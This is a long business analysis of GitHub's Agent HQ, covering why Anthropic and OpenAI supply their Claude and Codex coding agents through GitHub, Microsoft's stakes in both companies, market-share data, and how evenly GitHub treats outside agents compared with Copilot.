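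In October, Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, said more than Lesse. He said Claude would pick up issues, create branches, write code and respond to pull requests "like any other collaborator", and he expected agents and developers to build software together "on the infrastructure you already trust". In the same announcement, Kyle Daigle promised AI inside "the workflow you already trust". Kathy Korevec, director of product at Google Labs, said Google's agent Jules would become "a native assignee", meaning programmers could give it an issue from GitHub's own menu. GitHub also named Cognition and xAI as future suppliers but printed no statement from either, and in February it had none from Google.

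These are endorsements for a partner's announcement, so they are weak evidence of motive. A supplier is unlikely to discuss fees there or mention that it competes with its host. But all four speakers gave the same reason, that programmers already work on GitHub. The companies' financial accounts and contracts better show what that access is worth to them.

### Why sell through a rival

Daigle said in October 2025 that 80% of developers new to GitHub used Copilot in their first week. Many newcomers therefore try GitHub's own AI before considering which agent they prefer. Appearing on the same menu as Copilot gives Anthropic and OpenAI a chance to attract people who might otherwise never look for another agent.

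Large companies take longer to win as customers. If Anthropic wanted to sell Claude Code to the retail group that owns Maya's shop, the group's buyers, lawyers and security staff would probably have to approve Anthropic as a supplier first. But the group already has a Copilot contract, so Daniel and the shop's administrator only have to change their settings to use Claude.

Anthropic was already doing much of its business through rivals before Claude arrived on GitHub. Customers of Amazon's and Google's cloud services supplied $2.16 billion of its revenue in 2025, or 47%, up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic收入结构曝光* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters. Amazon and Google bill these customers on Anthropic's behalf, and both also invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and compete with it, as 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic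 paid them about $351 million in fees, roughly 16 cents for each dollar of these sales. Its terms with GitHub aren't public, so we don't know whether selling through GitHub costs it more or less.

Anthropic can also profit when another company holds the customer relationship, because it earns most of its revenue from usage. 金融界 attributed about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue to customers who paid by usage and $789 million to subscriptions. Anthropic expects usage to bring in the great majority of its revenue for the foreseeable future. Coding agents use models heavily because a single task takes many calls.

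Copilot already offered Anthropic's models, so Anthropic could have earned money from GitHub's customers without supplying an agent. The agent probably helps Anthropic keep that business. Copilot's own agent can switch between the two companies' models, but the Claude agent runs only on Anthropic's models and Codex only on OpenAI's. While a customer uses either of those agents, GitHub can't shift the work to another company's model, even a cheaper one.

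Nobody outside the companies knows how much Copilot is worth to Anthropic. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, repeated some investors' unconfirmed guess that they were GitHub Copilot and Cursor, a code editor that competes with Microsoft's. The guess is plausible because both products rely heavily on Claude. Even if it is right, GitHub was paying for Claude models in Copilot, because the Claude agent didn't reach GitHub until 2026. Anthropic's revenue has since grown to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, so a customer that provided 12% of its revenue in 2025 could now be a minor one.

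OpenAI's income from the arrangement is even harder to work out. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and under terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, it no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. It is unclear from those terms whether OpenAI earns anything directly when a Copilot customer runs Codex. If it earns little, the benefit has to come later, from programmers who get to know Codex on GitHub and then pay OpenAI for it.

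The Assignees menu also lets both companies reach programmers before they have chosen an agent, whereas a programmer who opens Claude Code has already decided to use Claude. Maya hadn't chosen an agent when she opened the tax issue, and she tried Codex because it was on the list. Having merged its fix, she may well think of Codex first next time.

### What the suppliers give up

The drawback of this access is that GitHub keeps the customer relationship. Maya's shop has its contract with GitHub and pays GitHub, so Anthropic has no account manager who can call her to ask why she closed Claude's pull request or to offer the shop a bigger plan.

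Customers can also leave easily. 程 noted that many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. On GitHub, a programmer can switch without cancelling anything, because Codex and Copilot are on the same menu as Claude. A company that buys Claude Code directly has some reason to stay, such as the staff it has trained and the settings it has built up.

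GitHub also gets the most useful information. It keeps the session logs and can see whose fix Maya merged. Thousands of such choices would show which agent does better at which kind of work. Anthropic and OpenAI could use that information to improve their harnesses, but GitHub did not offer to share it with them in either of its two launch posts. GitHub makes a competing agent and can learn from all three agents.

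GitHub also sets the price, because it decides how much of a customer's allowance a Claude or Codex session uses. So Anthropic can't run a half-price month to attract Copilot users, and OpenAI can't charge them extra for a better version of its harness.

GitHub and Microsoft control where the agents appear, which can matter a lot to the companies that supply them. Microsoft's recent changes to VS Code, for example, left Codex hidden by default.

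Anthropic gives up a lot compared with selling Claude Code directly, but both it and OpenAI gained control compared with what they had on GitHub before. Anthropic had been supplying models to Copilot since late 2024. Under that arrangement, GitHub already controlled the customer relationship, the data, the price and the interface, and it wrote the model's instructions as well. The February launch offered the same customers Anthropic's own harness under Anthropic's name.

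### The suppliers' other outlets

Both companies could still sell their agents elsewhere. Anthropic had Claude Code, and OpenAI sold Codex through its own subscriptions and had a Codex desktop app.

Other toolmakers were also offering both agents, so Embiricos's phrase "everywhere code gets written" was a fairly literal description of OpenAI's sales policy. When GitHub extended the agents to its Business and Pro plans, the software company Tessl reported that Apple had recently added Claude and Codex to Xcode, its program for writing iPhone and Mac apps. Both agents were also available in the code editors of JetBrains, a Czech company whose products compete with VS Code.

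In Xcode or a JetBrains editor, a programmer generally watches the agent change the code, while on GitHub the agent can work unattended. A supplier that wants customers for both kinds of work has reason to offer its agent in both places.

Both companies were spreading their models across more clouds in the same period. Anthropic was already on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and in November 2025 it agreed to expand on Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI was more restricted because its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft kept its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models, exclusive to Azure. The April 2026 agreement lets OpenAI offer all its products on any cloud, although they still normally appear on Azure first. Foley noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026) that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds by then.

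Anthropic and OpenAI have so many outlets that neither has to rely on GitHub's goodwill. If GitHub moved Codex to the bottom of the menu, OpenAI would lose some customers on GitHub but could still reach many of them through its own app or another company's editor. GitHub can't use Claude or Codex to draw programmers away from rivals that offer them too.

### Microsoft's money in both companies

Microsoft has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the sums are far larger than the likely revenue from offering their agents on GitHub.

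Microsoft's holding in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion after a reorganisation in October 2025, when OpenAI put it at roughly 27% of the company. The Chinese technology site IT之家 still put it at about 27% the following July (*微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元*, 2026). Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a total cap that the two companies agreed in April 2026. As a customer, OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than Xbox did (Bishop, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, 2026).

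Microsoft's connection with Anthropic is newer and smaller. In November 2025, three weeks after GitHub announced Agent HQ, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing capacity. Microsoft invested the full $5 billion, according to IT之家, and booked a $3.2 billion gain on it in the quarter to June 2026. Anthropic has since listed on Nasdaq, raising $81.3 billion in November 2026 (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)).

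Anthropic's commitment to Azure has also grown. Sean reported that a filing of 2 November 2026 put the minimum commitment at $44.9 billion between that month and June 2033, compared with $121.3 billion for Google and $110.0 billion for Amazon. Anthropic owes Microsoft the money whether or not it uses the capacity. It can cancel only if Microsoft breaks the contract, or for any part of the capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

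These ties help explain why Microsoft could afford to let the two agents in. When a customer picks Codex over Copilot's agent, Microsoft still owns about a quarter of the company that benefits. A programmer who gives up Copilot and subscribes to Codex directly may also bring Microsoft some money through the revenue share, at least until OpenAI reaches the cap. Microsoft benefits from Claude mostly through the value of its shares in Anthropic, because the Azure minimum is fixed and doesn't rise when Claude is used more on GitHub.

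Microsoft's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI may also have affected which agents GitHub added first. Of the five suppliers that GitHub named in October 2025, these were the two in which Microsoft had invested, and their agents were the first to appear on GitHub's website. But they also made two of the best-known coding agents, which would have been reason enough to start with them.

The investments explain the plan as a whole much less well. Copilot had offered Claude models for a year before Microsoft invested in Anthropic, and GitHub named Anthropic's agent as part of the plan before Microsoft and Anthropic announced their deal, although they may already have been negotiating. GitHub also invited Google, which would be odd if the aim were to favour Microsoft's investments, since Google competes with Microsoft in cloud computing and office software and owns a stake in Anthropic.

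Microsoft also cannot simply tell either supplier what to do. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) described the big technology companies' stakes in AI developers as hedges on their own AI work and pointed out that none gives control. At Anthropic, for example, a company set up by the founders gets 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, while a class of shares held mainly by strategic business partners has no votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic supplies Claude to GitHub because it expects to gain from doing so, and could presumably stop if it no longer did, subject to any contract between them.

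Microsoft doesn't always favour the companies it invests in. Hale (2026) reported in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* that by October 2026 Microsoft was trying to stop its own employees from using Claude, as large technology companies tried to rely less on outside AI. The next month, GitHub added Anthropic's newest model to Copilot for its customers.

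## The sceptical account: defending GitHub's place in the market

Anthropic and OpenAI could reach programmers without GitHub, and by late 2025 their agents were drawing attention away from Copilot. Some outside observers therefore see the February launch as defensive. They think Copilot was losing ground, and that GitHub let the rival agents in because programmers who spent their days in other companies' tools might eventually store their code with those companies too.

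### The case for a defensive motive

Alex Heath made this argument in Sources the week GitHub announced Agent HQ. He wrote that Microsoft risked falling behind if GitHub moved too slowly, because tools such as Cursor were already running whole programming workflows. Microsoft may have started the boom in AI programming with Copilot, but Heath thought it now had to prove it could keep up. He also thought GitHub had a good chance of becoming the link between agents and code, since it already stored so much of it.

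A day before the conference, The New Stack's *GitHub Doubles Down on Openness for Its Next Chapter* (2025) said that Claude Code and Codex often seemed to have more mindshare than Copilot. That was a journalist's impression, and the publication's owner has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. But Kyle Daigle didn't dispute it in the interview. He said Copilot had started as a very good autocomplete tool, other tools had since specialised in different ways, and most people now used a mixture.

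TechTarget's *GitHub Agent HQ opens platform to third-party coding agents* describes a customer who fits the sceptics' account. Scott Gainous runs engineering at Hireology, which makes hiring software. His team had used Copilot for a long time but had recently paused it and moved towards Claude Code because of the benchmark results they were seeing. Agent HQ "could very well swing us back", he said. Hosting Claude therefore offered GitHub a way to win Hireology back. Gainous said this three months before the launch, so his remark shows that the plan appealed to him but not whether Hireology returned.

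*GitHub Universe 2025* (2025), by the research firm Forrester, supports only part of the account. It describes Microsoft as building a single platform for programmers around GitHub, VS Code and Azure DevOps, its other service for managing software projects. On that reading, Microsoft would lose much more than Copilot subscriptions if programmers left GitHub. But Forrester didn't say that Copilot was falling behind, and the customers it met were in no hurry to rely on agents. One compared doing so to "a trust fall". GitHub was therefore preparing for a demand that many large customers didn't yet have, which is consistent with worry about its future position but also with a simple belief in agents.

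The most direct evidence of motive comes from inside Microsoft. In January 2026, ITPro's *Microsoft is shaking up GitHub in preparation for a battle* relayed a Business Insider report that Microsoft was reorganising teams around GitHub to meet competition from Anthropic and Cursor. Later that year, The Information reported that Jay Parikh, the executive responsible for GitHub, had privately warned colleagues of a critical threat to it. A second article in The Information that week said he feared that coding tools from Cursor and Anthropic could eventually make GitHub obsolete. These warnings show that Parikh shared the sceptics' main fear, but he may have given them after the February launch, so they don't prove why GitHub opened Agent HQ to Claude and Codex.

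### Was Copilot losing ground?

JetBrains, which makes code editors, has asked programmers which AI tools they use at work. The January figures below come from *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026), which covers more than 10,000 professional programmers. The summer figures come from *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which covers more than 15,000.

| Tool | Used at work, January 2026 | Used at work, May–July 2026 |
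|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |

A few weeks before the launch, Copilot was still the most widely used of the four, but its growth had stalled. Claude Code had risen from about 3% in the spring of 2025. By the summer of 2026 Copilot had lost more than a quarter of its share, and nearly twice as many programmers were using Claude Code. JetBrains has a stake in this market because it sells its own AI tools. The summer figures are also somewhat ambiguous, because a programmer who ran Claude through a Copilot subscription could reasonably have named either product.

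Copilot was behind in a smaller survey even before the launch. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, polled nearly 1,000 engineers in January and February 2026. Claude Code was already the most used tool, and 46% loved it most, against 9% for Copilot, according to COR Summit. The newsletter's respondents may change tools sooner than most programmers, which would explain the difference from JetBrains's January result. On the day before the launch, Orosz (2026) wrote in the newsletter's *How 10 tech companies choose the next generation of dev tools* that almost every technology company seemed to be changing its programming tools, whereas eighteen months earlier the usual choice had been a Copilot licence and ChatGPT.

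Yet Copilot's sales were growing quickly. According to TechSpot, Microsoft reported 4.7 million paid subscribers in January 2026, up 75%, or about two million, in a year. Neowin's *Microsoft Q2 2026* reports that Pro+ subscriptions rose 77% in the last quarter of 2025 alone. Early access to Codex may have helped. These figures measure what people and their employers pay for, whereas JetBrains asks programmers what they use. A company can pay for a Copilot seat for every programmer even if half of them work in Claude Code.

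Copilot was strongest in large companies. In January, JetBrains found that 40% of programmers at companies with more than 5,000 employees used it. In the Pragmatic Engineer survey, the figure was 56% at companies with more than 10,000 employees. COR Summit attributed this to existing GitHub contracts and slow purchasing. The venture capital firm a16z found Copilot still leading among large enterprises, 65% of which preferred established suppliers when they had the option. These were the customers most worth keeping, and GitHub built the control plane for their administrators.

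The spending figures for 2026 are hard to apply to Copilot. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reported an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Claude Code and Codex took $24.0 billion of the $34.0 billion businesses spent on AI coding tools, up from about $1 billion the year before. Menlo attributed another $10.1 billion to independent companies such as Cursor and Cognition. Those two amounts account for the whole market, so Menlo may have counted Copilot somewhere else. The size of the market is also uncertain. Gartner's *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* (2026) put it at only $9.8 billion to $11.0 billion a year in April. Even with very fast growth since then, the two firms are probably measuring different things.

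A fourth measure is the number of pull requests that agents open. The research company Amplifying tracks public pull requests on GitHub that carry an agent's mark. Its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports that GitHub's own agent was opening about 45,000 a week in December 2025, against 18,800 for Claude Code. By late October 2026, Amplifying's weekly figures were 12,025 for GitHub's agent, 318,000 for Codex and 1.6 million for Claude Code. The comparison is rough, since the Claude Code and Codex numbers are estimates. The figures also leave out private projects, where Copilot does much of its business, and work that programmers do with Copilot in an editor. In late November, the count for GitHub's agent dropped to 170. The drop looks like a measurement error, because the count for Google's agent Jules fell from 23,134 to 9 over the same few weeks.

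When GitHub announced Agent HQ in October 2025, Copilot still had more users at work than any rival in JetBrains's surveys. Two months later, its agent was still opening more public pull requests than Claude Code. The sceptics were right that Copilot's position was declining, but most of the decline came after the launch and so can't have caused it. Hosting the rivals didn't stop the decline either.

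### How inviting rivals could protect GitHub

The sceptics' argument draws on a general theory about products from different companies that people use together, such as a computer and its operating system. A company with a strong position in one product benefits when competing versions of the other are interchangeable, because the makers of the other product then have to compete on price while customers still depend on the strong company. In the classic case, Microsoft's, buyers could replace one manufacturer's PC with another's, but their programs needed Windows. PC makers therefore competed for thin margins, and Microsoft kept much of the profit.

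GitHub's strong layer is code hosting, and agents are the layer next to it. If the Claude agent became too expensive or its work got worse, Maya could assign the shop's next issue to Codex that afternoon. Replacing GitHub would take much longer, because the shop's issues, past reviews and automated tests are there. GitHub would keep this advantage even if Copilot's own agent were the worst of the three, so a company whose agent was struggling might want to offer better ones.

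The same logic could work against GitHub. If Maya spent all day in Claude Code, and it fetched the code, ran the tests and organised the reviews, she might hardly notice where the repository was stored. She then couldn't do without Anthropic's product, while GitHub would be one of several places to keep files, which is the obsolescence Parikh warned about.

Futurum described GitHub's aim as becoming the "semi-neutral home" for whichever agents programmers preferred. The plan works best if agents are close substitutes, and Gartner was unsure whether they would be. If the best models keep improving quickly, companies that build both the model and the agent may gain an advantage. If cheaper models become good enough for most work, the advantage may move to whoever coordinates the agents, which would suit GitHub. So far the spending has favoured companies that build both, as Anthropic and OpenAI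 do. JetBrains concluded from its January survey that "product excellence now outweighs ecosystem lock-in", meaning that programmers would leave an integrated set of tools for a better agent.

GitHub also has fewer suppliers to play off against each other than Microsoft had PC makers. Jason Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that the first partners were mostly AI model companies trying to win over programmers. He wanted to know how GitHub would attract business software companies such as SAP and Salesforce. With only two outside agents available, either supplier could seriously harm GitHub by leaving.

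The theory would be much less plausible if programmers chose an agent first and then moved their code to wherever that agent worked best. The same would be true if agents remained so different that customers settled on one and never switched, because GitHub would then have little bargaining power however many agents it offered.

The history of Copilot weakens the narrower claim that GitHub opened up because it was losing. GitHub let Copilot users choose Anthropic's and Google's models in October 2024. In the Pragmatic Engineer's survey that year, Copilot and ChatGPT together received more mentions than all other tools combined, so GitHub was opening its product while it was still ahead. The layer theory can also explain this, because interchangeable models help the company that sells Copilot. But since the theory explains openness whether GitHub is ahead or behind, we can't use it to determine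 how much the threat of late 2025 contributed.

### Could the code itself move?

On 3 March 2026, a month after Codex arrived on GitHub, *OpenAI Is Developing an Internal Alternative to Microsoft’s GitHub* (Palazzolo and Holmes, 2026) reported that OpenAI was building a replacement for GitHub. The project was at an early stage, but OpenAI might eventually sell the service to customers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI is developing alternative to Microsoft's GitHub*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI building GitHub alternative after frequent platform outages and disruptions* reported that OpenAI's engineers had grown tired of GitHub's outages, some of which stopped them from saving or sharing code for up to several hours. OpenAI was therefore using GitHub to find customers for Codex while looking for a way to depend on it less.

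Cursor already has a product on the market. On 17 August, Cursor announced in *Origin Code Hosting* (2026) that it would host customers' code and pull requests, starting with an early test version for all paid plans. It also has plenty of money behind it. SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in June, and Origin was the company's first major product since then, according to Techzine's *Cursor challenges GitHub with its own code hosting service*. Dohmke's start-up is another competitor.

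Teams can use Origin, Cursor's code hosting platform, without leaving GitHub. They can connect their GitHub repositories and see them beside those that Cursor hosts. GitHub keeps the authoritative copy of the connected repositories, and comments on pull requests travel in both directions. 钟 (2026), in *Cursor 正式上线代码托管平台 Origin，与 GitHub 全球故障同日引爆 AI 编码竞赛*, explained that this was clever because a full move would mean transferring automated tests, compliance evidence and audit records and changing every engineer's habits, which almost no team would approve for a test product. But if programmers come to prefer reviewing code in Cursor, they will do more of their daily work there, and the authoritative copy may follow. Two of Origin's launch partners can already run a team's existing GitHub Actions jobs unchanged, which removes one obstacle to leaving. Cursor is making GitHub's repositories available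 inside its own product, roughly as GitHub did with Claude and Codex.

GitHub's unreliability has made the alternatives more attractive. About three and a half hours after Cursor began releasing Origin, GitHub had a worldwide failure lasting 6 hours and 42 minutes. Nearly 20% of requests involving issues and pull requests failed, as did almost half of some file downloads. In its monthly availability reports, GitHub listed ten incidents in April 2026, nine in May and eight in October. These counts are a poor guide to lost working time, because an incident can be short or affect only one feature. But The Information reported that frequent, major outages had annoyed large customers and led Microsoft to apologise.

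An outage may stop all of Maya's cloud agents, but Claude Code on her laptop could keep working on the local copy. She would need GitHub only to share the result.

Even so, there is little sign yet that code is leaving GitHub in large amounts. Agents now start 40% of pull requests, and GitHub had counted 17.9 billion pushes of code in 2026 by late October, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, as Constantin reported. A push is an upload that can contain one or more commits, the individual sets of changes that Git records. Commits had grown too. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) counted nearly 1 billion in 2025, and in 2026 Daigle reported 275 million a week, according to Claw Times (2026).

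Much of this work comes from the agents that were supposed to threaten GitHub. In Amplifying's sample of recent public pull requests, 16.9% carried Claude Code's mark. Daigle had told The New Stack that even when people used other tools, "Your code generally always kind of comes home to GitHub", and so far he has been right. That weakens the case for urgency, because if the code comes to GitHub whichever agent wrote it, GitHub can keep the repository without running the agent.

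The activity figures are inconclusive, however, because agents produce so much code that GitHub could grow quickly while losing share to other hosts. Cursor also sends pushes for connected repositories to GitHub, so a team could do all its reviewing in Cursor and still add to the 17.9 billion. GitHub would then pay for storage and traffic while Cursor had the programmers' attention. A better test would be how many new projects start elsewhere and how many established teams move their authoritative copy to another host.

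### GitHub's answer

GitHub's executives have been fairly open about the commercial motive. Daigle told The New Stack that programmers will always choose their own tools and that "fighting that is a losing battle". He also argued that more companies building more tools can only be good for programmers, whose needs change over time, and said he no longer used the editor he had started with. On this view, GitHub can protect its business by giving customers what they want, and its commercial motive for doing so is not suspicious.

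Hireology is an example of how GitHub could be defending its market position and still benefit customers. Gainous said managing several agents was "right at the heart" of what he was trying to solve for his team. If Agent HQ solved that problem, his programmers would get Claude and common controls, and GitHub would regain a subscription it had lost. The sceptics' evidence about market share doesn't show that customers were worse off.

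GitHub's interests could still diverge from those of its customers. To stop customers from leaving, GitHub needs Claude and Codex to be available and good enough, but it also has a competing agent, Copilot, to sell. Customers would want the outside agents to get every new feature as soon as Copilot does, but a defensive strategy gives GitHub much less reason to provide that.

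## How open and even-handed GitHub has been since

Of the five outside agents that GitHub promised in October 2025, only Claude and Codex seem to have arrived. In September 2026 GitHub was telling administrators about third-party agents "such as Claude and Codex". That wording could include others, but GitHub didn't mention Google's Jules, Cognition's Devin or an agent from xAI there, though it had promised all three again at the February launch. One of them could have joined later in the autumn.

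The delay may not be GitHub's doing, because all three companies have other ways to reach programmers and so have less to gain from joining. Google has its own command-line coding product, Antigravity. Cognition sells Devin Fusion, which combines models from Anthropic and OpenAI and competes with a product that GitHub launched in October 2026. SpaceX, which like xAI is one of Elon Musk's companies, owns Cursor, which competes directly with GitHub. But Anthropic and OpenAI joined even though they also had plenty of other outlets.

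### Models have been easier to add than agents

GitHub has been much quicker to accept other companies' models than their agents. Copilot users could choose models from Google and xAI while those companies' agents were still only promised. In November 2026 GitHub added Google's Gemini 4 Carbon for customers on the Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans.

GitHub has also gone beyond the original five suppliers. On 1 July it added Kimi K2.7 Code, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot (GitHub, 2026). This was the first open-weight model on Copilot's menu, meaning that its maker publishes the trained model for others to run. GitHub runs it on Microsoft's cloud. However, Copilot customers apparently could not choose an agent from Google that summer.

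Part of the reason is that a new model fits into a harness GitHub already operates, whereas a new agent needs its own app, its own permissions and an agreement about which company runs which part.

GitHub also has a commercial reason to prefer adding models to adding other companies' agents. An extra model makes Copilot more attractive, while an extra agent gives customers another reason to use something else. If Maya chooses Gemini 4 Carbon for the tax bug, GitHub's harness still does the work and Copilot's name is on the pull request. If she could choose Jules, Google's harness would do the work under Google's name.

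### Agent apps

On 2 June 2026 GitHub introduced agent apps, agents that its partners build and customers install from GitHub's marketplace. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* lists LaunchDarkly, Bright and Amplitude among the first partners, which also included Sonar and PagerDuty. Most of them make specialised tools. LaunchDarkly, for example, sells feature flags, switches that turn part of a program on for some customers and off for others. Amplitude analyses how people use a product, and PagerDuty alerts staff when something breaks.

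Suppose Maya wants to show the new pre-tax prices to a tenth of the shop's customers before everyone sees them. Daniel first has to allow agent apps for the enterprise, and then somebody has to install LaunchDarkly's app on the shop's account. The first time Maya uses the app, GitHub asks her to authorise it. After that she can assign it an issue, mention it in a pull request comment or give it a task from the Agents page, just as she can with Claude.

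An agent app is built quite differently from Claude. GitHub describes agent apps as "powered by Copilot cloud agent". The partner contributes specialist knowledge and a connection to its own systems, and GitHub's agent runs the task. LaunchDarkly therefore extends Copilot rather than competing with it. Agent apps make GitHub more open to companies that sell tools for programmers, but they do little for a company that wants to offer a rival agent. If Devin were an agent app, it would presumably be Cognition's tools attached to GitHub's agent, which is not what GitHub promised in 2025.

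When it introduced the apps, GitHub said it would let anyone build one "over the coming months", including companies that only wanted a tool for their own staff. Until then, partners had to join a waitlist. It is not clear whether GitHub has kept this promise. If it has, the retail group could build an agent that knows its refund rules and assign issues to it as well as to Claude and Codex.

This also partly answers analyst Jason Andersen's question about how GitHub would attract business software companies such as SAP and Salesforce. These companies could build an agent app without making their own coding agent. But the early partners were mostly companies that already sold to programmers.

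### A common format for plugins

A customer who has spent months adapting one agent to its work may find it hard to switch, no matter how many others GitHub offers. Much of that adaptation consists of skills, which are written instructions for particular jobs, and connections to outside tools through MCP. Maya's team might have a skill that explains how to release a new version of the shop, and a connection to the system that carries out the release.

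The skill and the connection could already work with several agents, but each agent required its own packaging, so the team had to maintain several versions. Agent Plugins 1.0, an open standard published on 6 August 2026, lets one package work in all compatible programs. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) lists its backers as Amazon's cloud division AWS, Cursor's maker Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, which makes tools for building websites. Google joined as a core maintainer the same day, and no single company controls the standard.

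Anthropic is conspicuously missing from that list, since it created MCP, one of the two things the standard packages. Claude may still be able to use the plugins, because a company can support a format without helping to publish it. But by then Claude was the agent customers were most likely to leave Copilot for, so Anthropic's support would matter more than that of most of the companies that signed.

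Even among the companies that signed, the format covers only skills and MCP connections, not custom agents, commands or hooks (actions that run automatically at set points in a task). A plugin can still include those for Copilot, in a separate folder that other programs ignore. If Maya's team relied heavily on them, it could take its release instructions to another agent but would have to rebuild the rest.

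Agent Plugins is still the clearest case of GitHub making it easier for customers to leave. Cursor's maker is a direct rival, and a customer can now move a plugin from Copilot to a compatible competitor with little work. Agent Plugins also fits the sceptics' theory, since GitHub benefits when agents are easy to swap.

### How Claude and Codex compare with Copilot's agent

GitHub gives outside agents some of the same conditions as its own, but Copilot tends to get new features first.

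| | Copilot's own agent | Claude and Codex on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Default for enterprises, May 2026 | Off | Off |
| Automatic security checks | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of model, individual plans | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Choice of model, business plans | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Use from Copilot's command-line program | Yes | Not among the listed places in June 2026 |
| Moving a cloud session between devices | October 2026 | Not announced with Copilot's |

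GitHub's default settings treated the three agents equally in May. Daniel has to turn on Claude and Codex, and at that time he also had to turn on Copilot's cloud agent, which GitHub blocked by default for people with a licence from an enterprise. That may have changed, because on 24 September GitHub (2026) announced "default enablement" of Copilot features for its Business and Enterprise plans.

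Companies can get new models more easily than new agents. GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) describes a policy that now gives Business and Enterprise customers new models automatically unless an administrator decides otherwise. The policy took effect gradually up to 1 September. It excludes open-weight models and those that require data retention, so Anthropic's Fable models stay off until someone enables them. Apart from those exceptions, Daniel's programmers can use a new Claude model in Copilot without anyone changing a setting, but the Claude agent stays off until administrators at two levels allow it.

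The difference is reasonable, because a new agent is another company's software with permission to change the code, while a new model inside Copilot's agent gets no permissions that the agent didn't already have. But it still steers customers towards Anthropic's model in GitHub's harness and away from Anthropic's own harness.

#### Sessions, the command line and review

In August Microsoft's Agent Host narrowed Copilot's early lead in background sessions, because it runs Claude too. Copilot moved ahead again in October, when GitHub announced that a programmer could start a cloud session on a phone, steer it from VS Code and check on it from github.com. The same session can continue in the Copilot app or at the command line, even if it began as a direct message in Slack or Microsoft Teams. GitHub presented this as a Copilot feature and didn't mention Claude or Codex sessions.

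The command line is a less serious omission. In June GitHub listed issues, pull requests, the Agents tab, the mobile app and VS Code as places to start a third-party agent, but not Copilot's command-line program. Anthropic and OpenAI both have their own command-line programs, so a programmer who works that way can use either agent directly, but loses the single subscription.

Copilot's agent also has an advantage in review. When GitHub announced Agent HQ in October 2025, it gave its own agent a first-pass review, in which Copilot checks the code before a person sees it. The June documentation for Claude and Codex lists the three security checks but not this review. Maya can ask Copilot to review Codex's fix once the draft exists, which adds a step.

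Maya could still run her three-way test despite these gaps. They matter more to someone who uses an agent all day, because each one makes Copilot slightly more convenient than Claude or Codex, and GitHub has tended to let gaps appear and close them later.

#### When new models arrive

For their first ten weeks on GitHub, Claude and Codex each ran on a single default model, according to *GitHub Agent HQ Model Selection* (2026). Customers could already choose a model for Copilot's agent, and GitHub extended that choice to companies on 19 February, eight weeks before offering it for the outside agents (*Copilot coding agent model picker for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, 2026). But GitHub had taken longer to add model choice to Copilot's agent, which launched in May 2025 and got the feature in December. The wait for Claude and Codex therefore looks more like the normal order of work than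 deliberate delay.

GPT-5.5 is a more awkward case. OpenAI's model came to Copilot in April 2026, but in June the Codex agent's list of models still went no higher than GPT-5.4. Customers who chose OpenAI's own agent on GitHub therefore seem to have been unable to use GPT-5.5 with it, though they could use the model elsewhere in Copilot.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because "in Copilot" can mean the chat feature, the editor or the agent, and GitHub doesn't keep all its model lists equally up to date. Its May list for Copilot's cloud agent was probably out of date, since it showed nothing newer than GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, even though GitHub had announced GPT-5.3-Codex for that agent in February. At about the same time, GitHub listed GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 for Codex, which would put Codex ahead of Copilot's agent if both lists were current. The June list for Codex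 could also have been out of date.

GitHub's announcements of new models show a more consistent difference. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 came out in September, GitHub listed ten places where customers could select it. The list included Copilot's agent but not the Claude agent, even though Anthropic makes both the Claude agent and the model.

A team that wants Anthropic's latest model immediately can therefore rely on Copilot more than on the Claude agent. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, reached Copilot on 9 November, the day Anthropic released it.

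### Copilot Fusion

In October 2026 GitHub let customers leave the choice of model to Copilot Fusion, a system that appears in the same menu as the models. The customer sets only the level of effort (Standard, High or Max). GitHub (2026) describes three ways Fusion can then handle a request.

- In the simplest, called Single, one model does the whole job. That would probably be enough for a spelling mistake on the shop's checkout page.
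- In Cascade, a cheaper model makes the first attempt and another model judges it. If the judge rejects the attempt, a stronger model starts again from scratch. With the tax bug, the shop would pay for the stronger model only if the cheap fix was poor.
- In Critique, one model writes a draft, a second reviews it without being able to change anything, and the first makes the revisions. A reviewer from another company might notice that nobody had tested tax-exempt goods.

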